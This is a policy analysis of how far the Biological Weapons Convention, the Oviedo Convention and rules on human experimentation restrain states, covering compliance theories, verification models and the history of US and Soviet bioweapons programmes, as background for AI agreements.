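# Treaties on biological weapons, human cloning and human experimentation: how far they restrain states, and what that means for AI agreements

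## What the treaties forbid and what bodies stand behind them

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans its parties from making or keeping biological and toxin weapons. The Council of Europe's 1997 Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine, usually called the Oviedo Convention, bans heritable genome editing, and a protocol to it bans cloning human beings. Rules against experimenting on people without their consent appear in a human rights covenant, the laws of war, the statute of a criminal court and two ethical codes. These instruments contain much of the international law on what states may do with the life sciences, and writers on AI governance often cite them as precedents.

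The treaties' value as precedents depends on how much they changed states' behaviour. Kiribati, which joined the BWC in 2025, will almost certainly never build a biological weapon, but it would almost certainly never have built one outside the treaty either. It complies with the treaty because its behaviour matches what the treaty requires, whatever the reason. A treaty restrains a state only when it stops the state from doing something it would otherwise have done. If the only members were states with no interest in doing what the treaty forbids, it could have perfect compliance and no restraint.

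People easily move from what states did under a treaty to what the treaty caused. In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Richard Guthrie, who has reported on BWC meetings since 2006, observes that biological weapons did not become as widespread as many commentators feared, and he credits the BWC with a major part in that. Whether the credit is deserved depends on what states would have done without the treaty, which its text and list of members cannot show. They do establish what counts as a breach, who could detect one and who could punish the offender. Detection is the task of verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on compliance by agreed procedures, such as declarations and inspections. Enforcement means the penalties that others impose on a state found in breach.

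### From a ban on use to a ban on possession

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibits the wartime use of poison gas and "bacteriological methods of warfare", but it left states free to develop, produce and stockpile both. Many states joined with a reservation that freed them from the ban if an enemy used such weapons first. In effect, they promised only not to use these weapons first, and they could keep a stockpile for retaliation without violating the protocol.

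The BWC bans the possession of biological weapons. It does not itself ban their use but reaffirms the 1925 protocol, as the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* points out. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), in its *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), describes the BWC as "effectively" prohibiting use as well, which makes sense, since a state would have to possess the weapons to use them.

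In Article I, which contains the main ban, parties undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification for" protective, prophylactic or other peaceful purposes. This is the general purpose criterion. The treaty does not list forbidden germs. A state may hold any agent, but only for a peaceful purpose and only in the types and quantities that purpose justifies. A separate clause, which has no exception for peaceful purposes, bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

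Because Article I covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production", the ban applies even to agents nobody had imagined in 1972, as soon as somebody makes them for a hostile purpose. A list of banned agents would have needed constant amendment. But this approach makes legality depend on purpose, which is hard to observe. Much of biology is dual use, which means that the same knowledge, materials and equipment serve both peaceful and prohibited ends. A vaccine plant and a weapons plant can share most of their machinery, and a government may lawfully keep a dangerous pathogen to test a vaccine against it. Article I sets no numerical limit on quantities. It also doesn't name research among the forbidden activities, so two governments can disagree in good faith about where research stops and development begins.

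Giordano (2025), in *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, an essay from the US National Defense University, argues that the broad wording that let the treaty survive fifty years of scientific progress now turns disputes into arguments about interpretation. The wording covers a malicious product more easily than the work that led to it. He presents this as a problem of the 2020s, but the wording was just as open in 1975, and the question of what it covers now applies to more laboratories.

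### What the other articles require

Article II gave each party nine months to destroy its stocks or divert them to peaceful use, but did not provide for anyone to check that they had done so. Article III forbids giving such weapons to anyone, or helping or encouraging anyone to acquire them.

Article IV obliges each party to prohibit and prevent the same acts at home, which extends the treaty to companies, universities and individual scientists. UNODA notes that the BWC lacks provisions that would make it apply automatically in national law, so each party must adopt its own measures and can choose how. Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) separately obliges all states, whether or not they are party to the BWC, to pass and enforce laws that keep biological weapons from non-state actors.

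The BWC has no inspectors and relies instead on Articles V and VI. Under Article V, parties undertake to consult one another when a problem arises. Under Article VI, a party that finds another in breach may lodge a complaint with the UN Security Council, and all parties must cooperate with any investigation the Council opens. But China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto a Council decision, including a decision to investigate, as the Arms Control Association stresses. All five are parties to the BWC, so each can block an investigation of itself or an ally. Russia lodged a complaint under Article VI in 2022 and lost the Council vote on it.

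Article X, by contrast, promises the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses of biology, which many poorer members expect in return for joining. This promise is awkward to keep because the same equipment can have peaceful and military uses, so a state that refuses to export it may be preventing a weapon or merely hampering a competitor. Exporting states want to make that decision alone, while importing states want to be able to challenge a refusal. Guthrie reports that this divide has lasted for decades and takes up considerable time at every review conference, the meeting of parties held roughly every five years.

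One more duty grew up outside the text. In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange yearly reports, known as confidence-building measures (CBMs), to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". As the BWC Implementation Support Unit sets out in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...* (2025), they now cover:

- research centres, laboratories and biodefence programmes
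- outbreaks of disease and similar events that toxins cause
- policy on publishing results
- national legislation
- past offensive and defensive programmes
- vaccine production facilities.

The reports are due each 15 April. Not every party sends one, and no body is responsible for checking whether they are true. CBMs have some value because other governments can compare them with what they already know, but they fall well short of verification. Negotiators spent the second half of the 1990s on a protocol that would have added verification, but the talks stopped in 2001. A working group that the parties created in 2022 has taken up the subject again, along with six others. According to Guthrie, its last scheduled session is 7 to 11 December 2026.

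### Members, staff and money

UNODA counts 189 parties to the Biological Weapons Convention. *Biological weapons and health security threats*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives the total as 190 after Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025. The UN figure looks right, since the Implementation Support Unit lists Comoros as the 188th party and Kiribati as the only other new one. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed without ratifying, which leaves them with the weaker duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have neither signed nor ratified.

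Membership dues are too low to keep any state out. UNODA estimates that membership would cost Djibouti, Eritrea or Somalia 21 dollars each, Chad 64 dollars and Israel 11,922 dollars. The poorest non-members are more likely held back by a lack of parliamentary time and administrative capacity. Egypt, Israel and Syria are the absences that matter for security, because they have fought one another and might have a military reason to keep the option of biological weapons. Near-universal membership is poor evidence of restraint, because joining costs other states little and, without inspections, exposes very little.

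The Implementation Support Unit, a small office in Geneva that the parties created in 2006, supports the treaty. It runs meetings, collects the CBMs and helps states join the treaty and pass laws to implement it. It has no mandate to judge compliance. The 2022 review conference decided to enlarge it from three staff to four; the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) lists five of its officers and an intern as the secretariat for that meeting. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a UN brochure with figures from September 2024, puts the convention's yearly budget at just over $2.1 million.

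The natural comparison is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 and employs roughly 500 people. In its budget decision for 2026 and 2027, the OPCW (2025) budgeted 82.9 million euros for 2026, including 33.2 million for verification, and approved 210 inspections under the treaty's article on civilian industry. Even if a euro is counted as one dollar, the 2026 budget is about forty times the BWC's, and the verification share alone is nearly sixteen times the BWC's whole budget.

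Members have not always paid this small sum on time. Arms Control Law's *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament* (2017) reproduces a letter from March 2017 in which Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the treaty's three depositaries, warned fellow members that the remaining money would cover the unit's staff contracts only until the end of April. A working capital fund set up in 2018 has eased the problem, but late payment persists, according to CBW Events' *End of the first week* (2024). At the meeting that report describes, the United States suggested a BWC organisation with about half the OPCW's annual cost, and Kazakhstan promoted its own plan for an International Agency for Biological Security. CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025) describes more modest ideas, and estimates a first phase of strengthening at two to three times the present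 budget, which is still less than a tenth of what the OPCW spends.

Any of this needs consensus, which the parties have had trouble reaching even on procedure. At their annual Meeting of States Parties in December 2025, planned for three days, they could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure, and the meeting adopted its report and closed on the first day. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting of States Parties* (2025) attributes a run of such purely procedural meetings since 2022 to Russian objections to admitting observers.

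### The Oviedo Convention and its protocols

No worldwide treaty bans human cloning, and the UN General Assembly's 2005 declaration on the subject is not binding. The binding rules are European. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits reproductive cloning, but it applies only to EU institutions and to member states when they apply EU law. The Oviedo Convention and its protocols go further, but only for the states that have ratified them.

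Parties to the convention may protect people more strictly than it requires, but not less. Article 5 requires free and informed consent for any medical intervention. Article 16 allows research on a person only if no alternative of comparable effectiveness exists, the risks are not out of proportion to the potential benefits, a competent body has approved the project after independent review, and the person has given express, specific and documented consent, which they can withdraw at any time. Article 17 makes limited exceptions for people who cannot consent, such as young children.

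Article 13 allows changes to the human genome only for preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes, and only if the aim is not to alter the genome of any descendants. That rules out heritable genome editing, which changes genes in an embryo, egg or sperm so that the change passes down. Because the restriction on heritable changes depends on the aim, it does not forbid cancer treatments that can damage a patient's egg or sperm cells as a side effect. Article 18 forbids creating human embryos for research. Where national law permits research on existing embryos outside the body, the article requires only that the law give them "adequate protection".

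The 1998 cloning protocol prohibits any intervention that seeks to create a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead, and defines "identical" as sharing the same nuclear genes. It clearly covers reproductive cloning, which aims at the birth of a child. It covers research cloning, which stops at the embryo, only if the embryo counts as a "human being", a term the drafters left to national law to define. The Netherlands declared when it signed that it took the term to cover only people who have been born. A second protocol, from 2005, expands the rules on research with provisions on ethics committees, prisoners, pregnant women and emergencies. It also obliges researchers and sponsors based in a party state to respect its principles when they work in a country that has not joined.

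Twenty-nine of the Council of Europe's 46 members have ratified the convention, six of them with reservations. About two dozen have ratified the cloning protocol and about a dozen the research protocol. Germany and the United Kingdom never signed the convention. The British government found it too restrictive, since British law lets scientists create embryos for research under licence. In Germany critics found it too permissive, above all on research with people who cannot consent. Australia, Canada, Japan and the United States could have signed because they took part in the drafting, but did not. Membership is voluntary, and the states that joined are disproportionately those that had little to give up. A state whose laboratories already do what the convention forbids has good reason to stay out, as the British case suggests.

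Enforcement rests with national law. Parties must provide courts, compensation and appropriate sanctions at home, and the Council's Secretary General may ask a government to explain how its law gives effect to the convention. Under Article 29, a party's government or the committee that oversees the convention may ask the European Court of Human Rights for an advisory opinion on how to interpret the text, without direct reference to any pending case. This power has produced very little. The committee sent its first request in 2019, on the involuntary treatment of psychiatric patients, and the Court declined to answer in 2021 because it considered the questions outside its competence. Individuals cannot sue under the Oviedo Convention alone, but they may cite it in a case brought under the older European Convention on Human Rights.

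### Rules on human experimentation

These rules come from courts, diplomats and doctors, and they differ a good deal in whom they bind.

- **The Nuremberg Code (1947).** American judges set out ten principles in their judgment on Nazi doctors, and the first calls the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". The code is part of a judgment. No state has ever ratified it.
- **The Geneva Conventions (1949).** Every state is a party. The conventions forbid medical or scientific experiments on prisoners of war, and on civilians in enemy hands, that the person's own treatment does not call for. Biological experiments on them are a "grave breach", which obliges every party to search for suspects and either try them or hand them over. A government's experiments on its own soldiers and citizens mostly fall outside these provisions.
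- **Article 7 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966).** Here the protection does extend to a state's own people, in peace as in war: no one may undergo medical or scientific experimentation without free consent, and governments may not suspend the rule in an emergency. More than 170 states are parties. China has signed and not ratified. The Human Rights Committee, a panel of independent experts, reviews periodic reports from governments and hears individual complaints against states that accept that procedure, but it cannot compel anyone to act on its findings.
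- **The Rome Statute (1998).** The founding treaty of the International Criminal Court makes biological experiments, and certain other medical or scientific experiments, war crimes. It has about 125 parties; China, India, Russia and the United States are not among them. The Court tries individuals, never states, and only for crimes with the required link to an armed conflict or to another crime in the statute.
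- **The Declaration of Helsinki (1964, last revised in 2024).** The World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' associations, wrote this code for physicians. It binds doctors and not states, and it acquires legal force only where a national law, a regulator or an ethics committee adopts it.

On paper, a person can go to prison for an unlawful experiment, while a state that breaches the BWC faces whatever the Security Council or other governments decide to do. The table compares the instruments with one another and with the chemical weapons treaty.

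| Instrument | What it bans | Binding on states? | Parties | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Use of chemical and biological weapons in war | Yes | Nearly 150 | None in the text; the UN Secretary-General can investigate alleged use | None in the text |
| BWC, 1972 | Development, production, stockpiling, acquisition, retention and transfer of biological weapons | Yes | 189 | None; consultation and unchecked yearly reports | Complaint to the Security Council, subject to veto |
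| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons | Yes | 193 | Declarations and OPCW inspections | Loss of rights in the OPCW, collective measures, referral to the UN |
| Oviedo Convention, 1997 | Heritable genome editing; creation of embryos for research; research without the required consent | Yes | 29 | Explanations at the Secretary General's request | National courts; the European Court gives only advisory opinions |
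| Cloning protocol, 1998 | Creation of a human being genetically identical to another | Yes | About two dozen | As for the Oviedo Convention | As for the Oviedo Convention |
| Research protocol, 2005 | Research without consent or ethical review, with defined exceptions to consent | Yes | About a dozen | Ethics committees review projects; no international inspection | As for the Oviedo Convention |
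| Nuremberg Code, 1947 | Experiments without voluntary consent | No | None | None | None of its own |
| Geneva Conventions, 1949 | Experiments on prisoners of war and protected civilians | Yes | All states | Red Cross visits to detainees; inquiry at a party's request | Duty to try or hand over suspects |
| Civil rights covenant, Article 7, 1966 | Experiments without free consent | Yes | More than 170 | Periodic reports to the Human Rights Committee | Findings without power to compel |
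| Rome Statute, 1998 | Biological and certain other experiments, as war crimes | Yes, but the Court tries individuals | About 125 | The prosecutor's investigations | Trial and imprisonment |
| Declaration of Helsinki, 1964 | Research that breaches its ethical rules, including those on consent | No; it addresses doctors | None | Ethics committees, where national rules require them | Professional discipline, where national rules provide it |

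## Why a treaty might or might not change what states do

Without inspectors or reliable enforcement, the BWC depends heavily on its parties choosing to comply. Political scientists disagree about why states keep such treaties. Some think that governments generally try to keep their promises. Others suspect that the treaties require little, or that the governments that joined had nothing to give up. Still others think that states comply because stigma makes some weapons hard even to propose. The right response to a violation depends on its cause, since a government that breaks a rule through confusion or poverty needs help, while one that does so on purpose needs a reason to stop.

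### Governments that mean to comply

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assume that states tend to keep their treaties. Officials are short of time, and following an existing rule is quicker than weighing its benefits and drawbacks each time it applies. Governments also spend years shaping a treaty to suit their interests before they sign it. Most officials accept that they ought to obey the law, so anyone in a ministry who proposes an outright violation would find it hard to persuade colleagues.

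A treaty can also change how other states react. Chayes and Chayes give the example of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against missiles. Without the treaty, a new Soviet missile defence would have provoked a limited American response, but building the same system in breach of the treaty would have put all cooperation between the two countries at risk. A treaty could plausibly cause restraint in this way, because a state would face a stronger reaction to something it was previously free to do.

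Chayes and Chayes think most apparent breaches come from ambiguous wording, a lack of capacity, or the time social and economic changes take. Incapacity could explain why a poor state has not passed the laws that Article IV of the BWC requires, but not why a government runs its own weapons programme, because any state can refrain from building a weapon. Chayes and Chayes make the same point about the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

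Ambiguity is a bigger problem for the BWC, which makes the legality of a laboratory's work depend on its purpose. In the 1980s the US Defense Department had a legal unit check that its tests of space-based missile defences complied with the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The unit applied its rules conscientiously, but the rules were classified and often relied on design limits that outsiders might not be able to observe. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on those terms. Staff at a biodefence laboratory may similarly know that their work is lawful but have no easy way to show it.

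Chayes and Chayes say that nobody can test whether states generally tend to comply with treaties, but they defend the idea as a useful working assumption. Their narrower claim, that governments seldom flout a treaty deliberately, is testable. Records of leaders in capable states knowingly ordering programmes that a treaty clearly forbids would count against it, especially if such cases made up a large share of known breaches. They already accept that a government may sign a human rights treaty to please an audience, with little intention of carrying it out, and this exception matters for the rules on human experimentation.

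### Treaties that require little

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high but dispute what follows from it. They imagine a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts and finds that orchestras with fewer rehearsals make no more mistakes than others. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments, too, can choose treaties they will find easy to keep.

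Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth of cooperation as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Restraint is how much the treaty actually changes what they do. In their model, two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent agree to lower them, and each can punish cheating by raising its tariffs again. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Two periods of retaliation are enough to deter cheating on a cut of 5 per cent, but even permanent retaliation cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 per cent. A punishment deters cheating only if the cheat loses at least as much from it as it gained by cheating, however much the victim was harmed.

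Between 1954 and 1978, an international regime tried to limit the oil that tankers discharged at sea, with little success. The rules then changed to require separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect. The tanks were easy to check, which fits the managerial emphasis on transparency, but ports could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Downs and colleagues argue that transparency would have achieved little without that penalty. Biology has no obvious equivalent of the ballast tank, because so much of its equipment is dual use.

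The BWC is shallow for Kiribati, which has to change almost nothing to comply, and deep for a government that wants a biological weapon, so an average compliance rate mixes easy cases with hard ones. A treaty that demanded large changes and held without any credible threat of punishment would be evidence against Downs and colleagues. They concede that the nuclear and conventional arms treaties at the end of the Cold War look like this, but question how deep those treaties were, because the Soviet system that would have continued the arms race was disappearing. They may be right, but the theory becomes difficult to refute if every apparent counterexample can be reclassified as shallow.

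### States that would have behaved the same way

Even a demanding treaty can attract states that already do what it requires. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (Von Stein 2005) examines this problem using Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, under which members agree not to restrict payments for current transactions such as imports. If governments accept the article only once they are ready to comply, comparing those that have accepted it with those that have not will overstate its effect. Researchers also have to account for reasons for joining that they cannot observe directly, and they disagree about which statistical methods to use.

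Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, reply that a treaty can both screen its members and constrain them. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 20 per cent of states outside a treaty build a forbidden weapon and 2 per cent of members do, but that 4 per cent of members would have built it without the treaty. Most of the gap between 20 and 2 comes from which states joined, but the treaty still halved the share of members that built the weapon.

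Britain's reasons for staying out of the Oviedo Convention make it natural to suspect selection, meaning that the states that joined were those already inclined to comply. Selection explains less about the BWC, because joining is so easy that even a government with a secret programme has no strong reason to refuse. It would count against selection if states that were likely to do what a treaty forbids joined anyway and then stopped, particularly if similar states outside the treaty carried on.

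### Weapons that leaders will not consider

Richard Price's *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) and Nina Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) argue that stigma can restrain states in a way not captured by cost-benefit calculations. Once people regard a weapon as abhorrent, an adviser who suggests using it has to justify even raising the idea, and many advisers will never raise it. Stigma can also affect leaders who dislike it. Tannenwald describes members of the Eisenhower administration who wanted to break down the taboo on nuclear weapons because it limited their options.

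If a taboo restrains states, we would expect them to hold back even when they have little reason to fear retaliation, and to hide or deny any violations. Secrecy is weak evidence of a taboo, though, because a government that only feared sanctions would also hide a programme. Private records of what leaders said are better evidence. The taboo account would gain support if leaders rejected a weapon they believed would work because using it would be shameful. It would lose support if they discussed the weapon like any other and dropped it because it was unreliable or expensive.

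It is also unclear how much of this restraint the treaty caused. The preamble to the BWC describes the use of biological weapons as "repugnant to the conscience of mankind", which suggests that the stigma predates the treaty. The treaty may have reinforced the stigma by removing the excuse that everyone else had a stockpile. States can also respect a stigma against using biological weapons while secretly possessing them, and the BWC was meant to end possession.

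### How much inspection a state can accept

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that governments seldom let each other's inspectors in, even when they fear cheating, because an inspector who can find a hidden weapon may also learn where a base is vulnerable or how weak an army has become. Inspectors must therefore see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspectors' own government would gain by breaking the agreement and exploiting what they learned.

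In their model, one state can arm secretly and another can monitor it. Each attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, monitoring exposes the attempt with probability τ. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the first state will comply if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

S is the largest reward the other state can offer for compliance, and a state caught cheating loses it. G is how much better off a state is if it cheats successfully than in the punishment outcome. The left side is the expected loss from cheating and the right side is the expected gain, so the formula sets a minimum for τ. A second condition sets a maximum, above which the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. An agreement is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. If monitoring revealed nothing useful in a conflict, a deal would always be possible,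 and the monitoring would never have to be perfect.

Two of the model's assumptions fit biology badly. Coe and Vaynman assume that everyone learns immediately when a state succeeds in arming, but a government might keep a finished biological weapon secret for years. Only detection could then trigger the penalty, and τ would have to be higher. They also assume that monitoring never produces a false alarm.

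Coe and Vaynman's evidence includes Iraq between 1990 and 2003. The office responsible for concealing Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have helped it find ways to remove him. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. The first claim is better supported than the second, which assumes that clear evidence of disarmament would have satisfied the United States.

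Scholars of the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s disagree about how much monitoring is enough. Coe and Vaynman consider the treaties a success because spies could easily see large warships under construction, and the participants regarded small excesses in tonnage as marginal. Downs and colleagues cite historians who found that Japan broke the rules systematically, that one of its cruisers exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent, and that the United States missed most of the violations. Monitoring can therefore be good enough to prevent a secret fleet but still miss a lot of cheating. That level of monitoring may be too low for biological weapons, because a small weapons programme could matter more than a few thousand extra tons on a cruiser.

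### Where biology falls on the two scales

Nearly all military technology has some civilian use, so calling biology "dual use" explains little by itself. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) distinguish two properties of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, given its physical features, how it is developed and deployed, and how quickly it can be converted. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Inspections are more necessary when distinguishability is low, but they might expose more secrets when integration is high. Vaynman and Volpe rated 24 weapons technologies on both properties, and they intend the scales to help with newer technologies such as AI.

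| | Limited, specialised uses | Widespread military and civilian uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range rockets since 1970: few obstacles | Warships: inspections might expose too much, but states can often rely on their own intelligence |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology, chemical weapons, biology from 1915 to 1953: states need close inspections but can tolerate them | Biology since 1953, cyber weapons, drones: states need close inspections and cannot tolerate them |

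Military and civilian uses of biology have been hard to distinguish throughout, because the agents are microscopic and many have peaceful uses. Biology also became more integrated into the economy after 1953, as molecular biology developed and biotechnology spread. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone" for arms control. They count the BWC as a flawed exception that supports their theory because states could not verify it. That is generous to the theory, which predicts that such agreements will not emerge at all, whereas the BWC shows that states will sometimes sign a ban they cannot verify.

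The comparison with chemicals is also less settled than it appears in the table. Vaynman and Volpe describe both chemical and biological weapons as handled by specialised military units, while the related civilian industries extend through much of the economy. They nevertheless put chemical technology in the more hopeful category because of its limited military role, and chemicals did get a treaty with inspections. If biology belongs there too, its main problem is detection, and better methods could help. If it belongs in the dead zone, the fear of exposing company secrets or gaps in a country's biodefences will obstruct better detection.

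A working verification system for biology that governments accepted without losing important secrets would be strong evidence against the dead zone. Coe and Vaynman's theory would be weaker if states often refused inspections that were effective and harmless to their security.

### Two invented examples

Suppose a secret programme is worth 10 units to a government, which keeps that benefit even if it is caught, and being caught does it 50 units of harm. Cheating would then leave the government worse off on average if the chance of detection were above 20 per cent, because the expected harm would exceed 10 units. Inspectors who caught only one cheat in four would therefore be enough to deter it.

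That result assumes that every detected cheat is punished. If the Security Council punished only one in four, the average penalty would fall to 12.5, and the chance of detection would have to exceed 80 per cent for a state to expect to lose by cheating. If vetoes meant that only one in five was punished, the average penalty would be 10, and even perfect detection would not be enough, so better inspections could not make up for the vetoes.

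False alarms are a separate problem. If 2 of 1,000 sites are illicit, an inspection that catches 80 per cent of illicit sites but wrongly flags 5 per cent of lawful ones will flag, on average, 1.6 illicit sites and 49.9 lawful ones. Only about 3 per cent of the flagged sites would be illicit. A government that imposed penalties for every flagged site would almost always be wrong, and the accused could reasonably object on those grounds.

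A flag should therefore lead to another check before anyone makes an accusation. If a second inspection had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 34 per cent of the sites flagged twice would be illicit. After a third, about 89 per cent of the sites flagged every time would be. An illicit site would have a 51 per cent chance of being flagged in all three inspections, still well above the 20 per cent needed in the first example if punishment were certain. Inspectors could also use intelligence to choose sites. If it narrowed the search to 20 sites that included both illicit ones, about 64 per cent of the sites flagged in a single inspection would be illicit.

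Repeated checks also ease the trade-off between transparency and security, because only about 50 of the 1,000 sites would face the more intrusive second stage. The United States similarly limited intrusive inspections when it negotiated the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles with the Soviet Union. It dropped its demand for inspections "anytime, anywhere" in favour of close access to one production facility, with a sensor that could identify banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones. In biology, later checks would need to draw on different kinds of evidence, such as purchase records and staff interviews, because a vaccine plant that looks suspicious for an innocent reason will probably look just as suspicious if the same check is repeated.

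## Secret programmes and abandoned ones: what archives and defectors show

When President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, the United States had a working biological arsenal and no treaty obligation to give it up. It had not ratified the Geneva Protocol, and the BWC was still a British draft. Many of the documents behind his decision are now public, so historians can compare what officials told one another in secret with what Nixon told the press.

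### Why Nixon gave up biological weapons

In April 1969 Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, asked Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, for a review of chemical and biological weapons because he expected criticism of these weapons to grow. Wampler (2001), in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, attributes much of that criticism to the Vietnam War, in which American forces were using tear gas and herbicides.

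The review was mostly about whether the weapons were useful. In October the staff of the National Security Council, the body that advises the president on foreign and military policy, summarised it in a top-secret paper. They described biological agents as cheap and highly toxic, but unpredictable and hard to confine to a target. Retaliation with them would come too late to achieve much, because an attack takes time to notice and a counterattack takes more time to make anyone ill. In an all-out nuclear war the weapons would probably be redundant. The staff concluded that lethal agents had "no clearly defined military utility" and that the political consequences of a full arsenal would be unacceptable. Every agency except possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to keep only defensive research.

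The weapons may have worked better than this suggests. *Biological warfare*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology that discusses Ed Regis's history of the programme, says Nixon ended the American effort just as it "finally reached fruition" after 25 years. But a weapon that works as intended may still add nothing to what a state can already do with nuclear weapons.

The weapons' low cost was also an argument for giving them up. The staff noted that almost any industrial nation could produce the agents. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and former colleague of Kissinger, argued that a country with nuclear weapons had little to gain from a cheap means of mass killing and a lot to lose if poorer countries acquired one. It is hard to tell how much this mattered to Nixon because, as Wampler points out, neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentions the decision in his memoirs.

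Nixon's decision on chemical weapons helps to separate these motives. The Geneva Protocol covered both chemical and biological weapons, and protesters objected to both. Yet the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which Kissinger sent out, kept a chemical arsenal for deterrence and retaliation. That arsenal held about 30,000 tons of agent. Its defenders argued that a chemical reply would force an attacker's troops to work in masks and protective clothing too, and nobody had found a comparable use for biological weapons. If stigma or protest had been enough to make Nixon give up biological weapons, he should have given up chemical weapons as well.

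Stigma still mattered, since it presumably accounts for much of the "political costs" the staff counted. But they weighed it alongside reliability and timing, as they might have for any other weapon. This gives little support to the idea of a taboo so strong that officials will not even consider the weapon.

Nixon's order left unclear whether it covered toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. Because toxins cannot multiply as germs do, Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, classed them as chemicals. That would have let the army keep them, and the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep that option. In February 1970 Nixon renounced toxins too, whether made by bacteria or by chemical synthesis. He was not giving up much. Wampler's documents list 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin in the stockpile, but the Joint Chiefs thought only one toxin, an incapacitating one, was worth further research.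 The United States also couldn't yet make toxins by synthesis, so keeping them would probably have meant continuing to produce them from bacteria, which would have made the renunciation of biological weapons hard to believe.

### What the treaty added to a decision already made

The BWC did not cause this restraint, because it did not exist yet. In the staff paper, American support for the British draft depended on Nixon's decision. The United States could back the draft if he chose defensive research only, but not under the other options. Diplomacy may have affected the timing. Charles Yost, the American ambassador to the United Nations, warned Kissinger that his delegation would be in difficulty if the policy remained unsettled, according to the State Department's guide to the declassified papers, *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. Britain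 had also given up its weapons before it proposed the ban.

The treaty could, however, make the decision harder to reverse. A president can secretly cancel a predecessor's memorandum with another. Once the United States had ratified the BWC in 1975, a president who wanted the weapons back had to choose between a secret breach and an open withdrawal, which requires three months' notice and an explanation to the Security Council. In 1990 a federal law implementing the treaty made it a crime to develop biological weapons, so officials who helped with a secret breach would also have risked prison.

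Chemical weapons offer a rough comparison. The United States stopped producing them in 1969 too, but the Reagan administration resumed production in 1987, when no treaty forbade it. It never resumed production of biological weapons. The BWC may be part of the reason, but the armed forces also had more use for chemical weapons than for biological ones. Papers from 1969 and 1970 cannot show whether any later president wanted biological weapons and held back because of the BWC.

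Even the original renunciation was incomplete. In 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church found evidence that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had kept a small stock of agents and toxins against Nixon's orders, including, by Wampler's account, 100 grams of anthrax. The committee held its hearings in September, about six months after the BWC came into force, so the nine months that Article II allows for destroying stocks had not yet run out. The agency had clearly disobeyed the president, but it is less clear that the United States had broken the treaty. Leaders who sincerely intend to comply may not know what one of their own agencies has in storage.

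### The Soviet Union signs and expands

The Soviet Union negotiated the final text of the BWC with the United States and was one of the treaty's three depositaries. Leitenberg recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the Soviet Union at first opposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, then changed its position in 1971. It signed the BWC in April 1972. At about the same time, its leaders committed to a huge new biological weapons programme.

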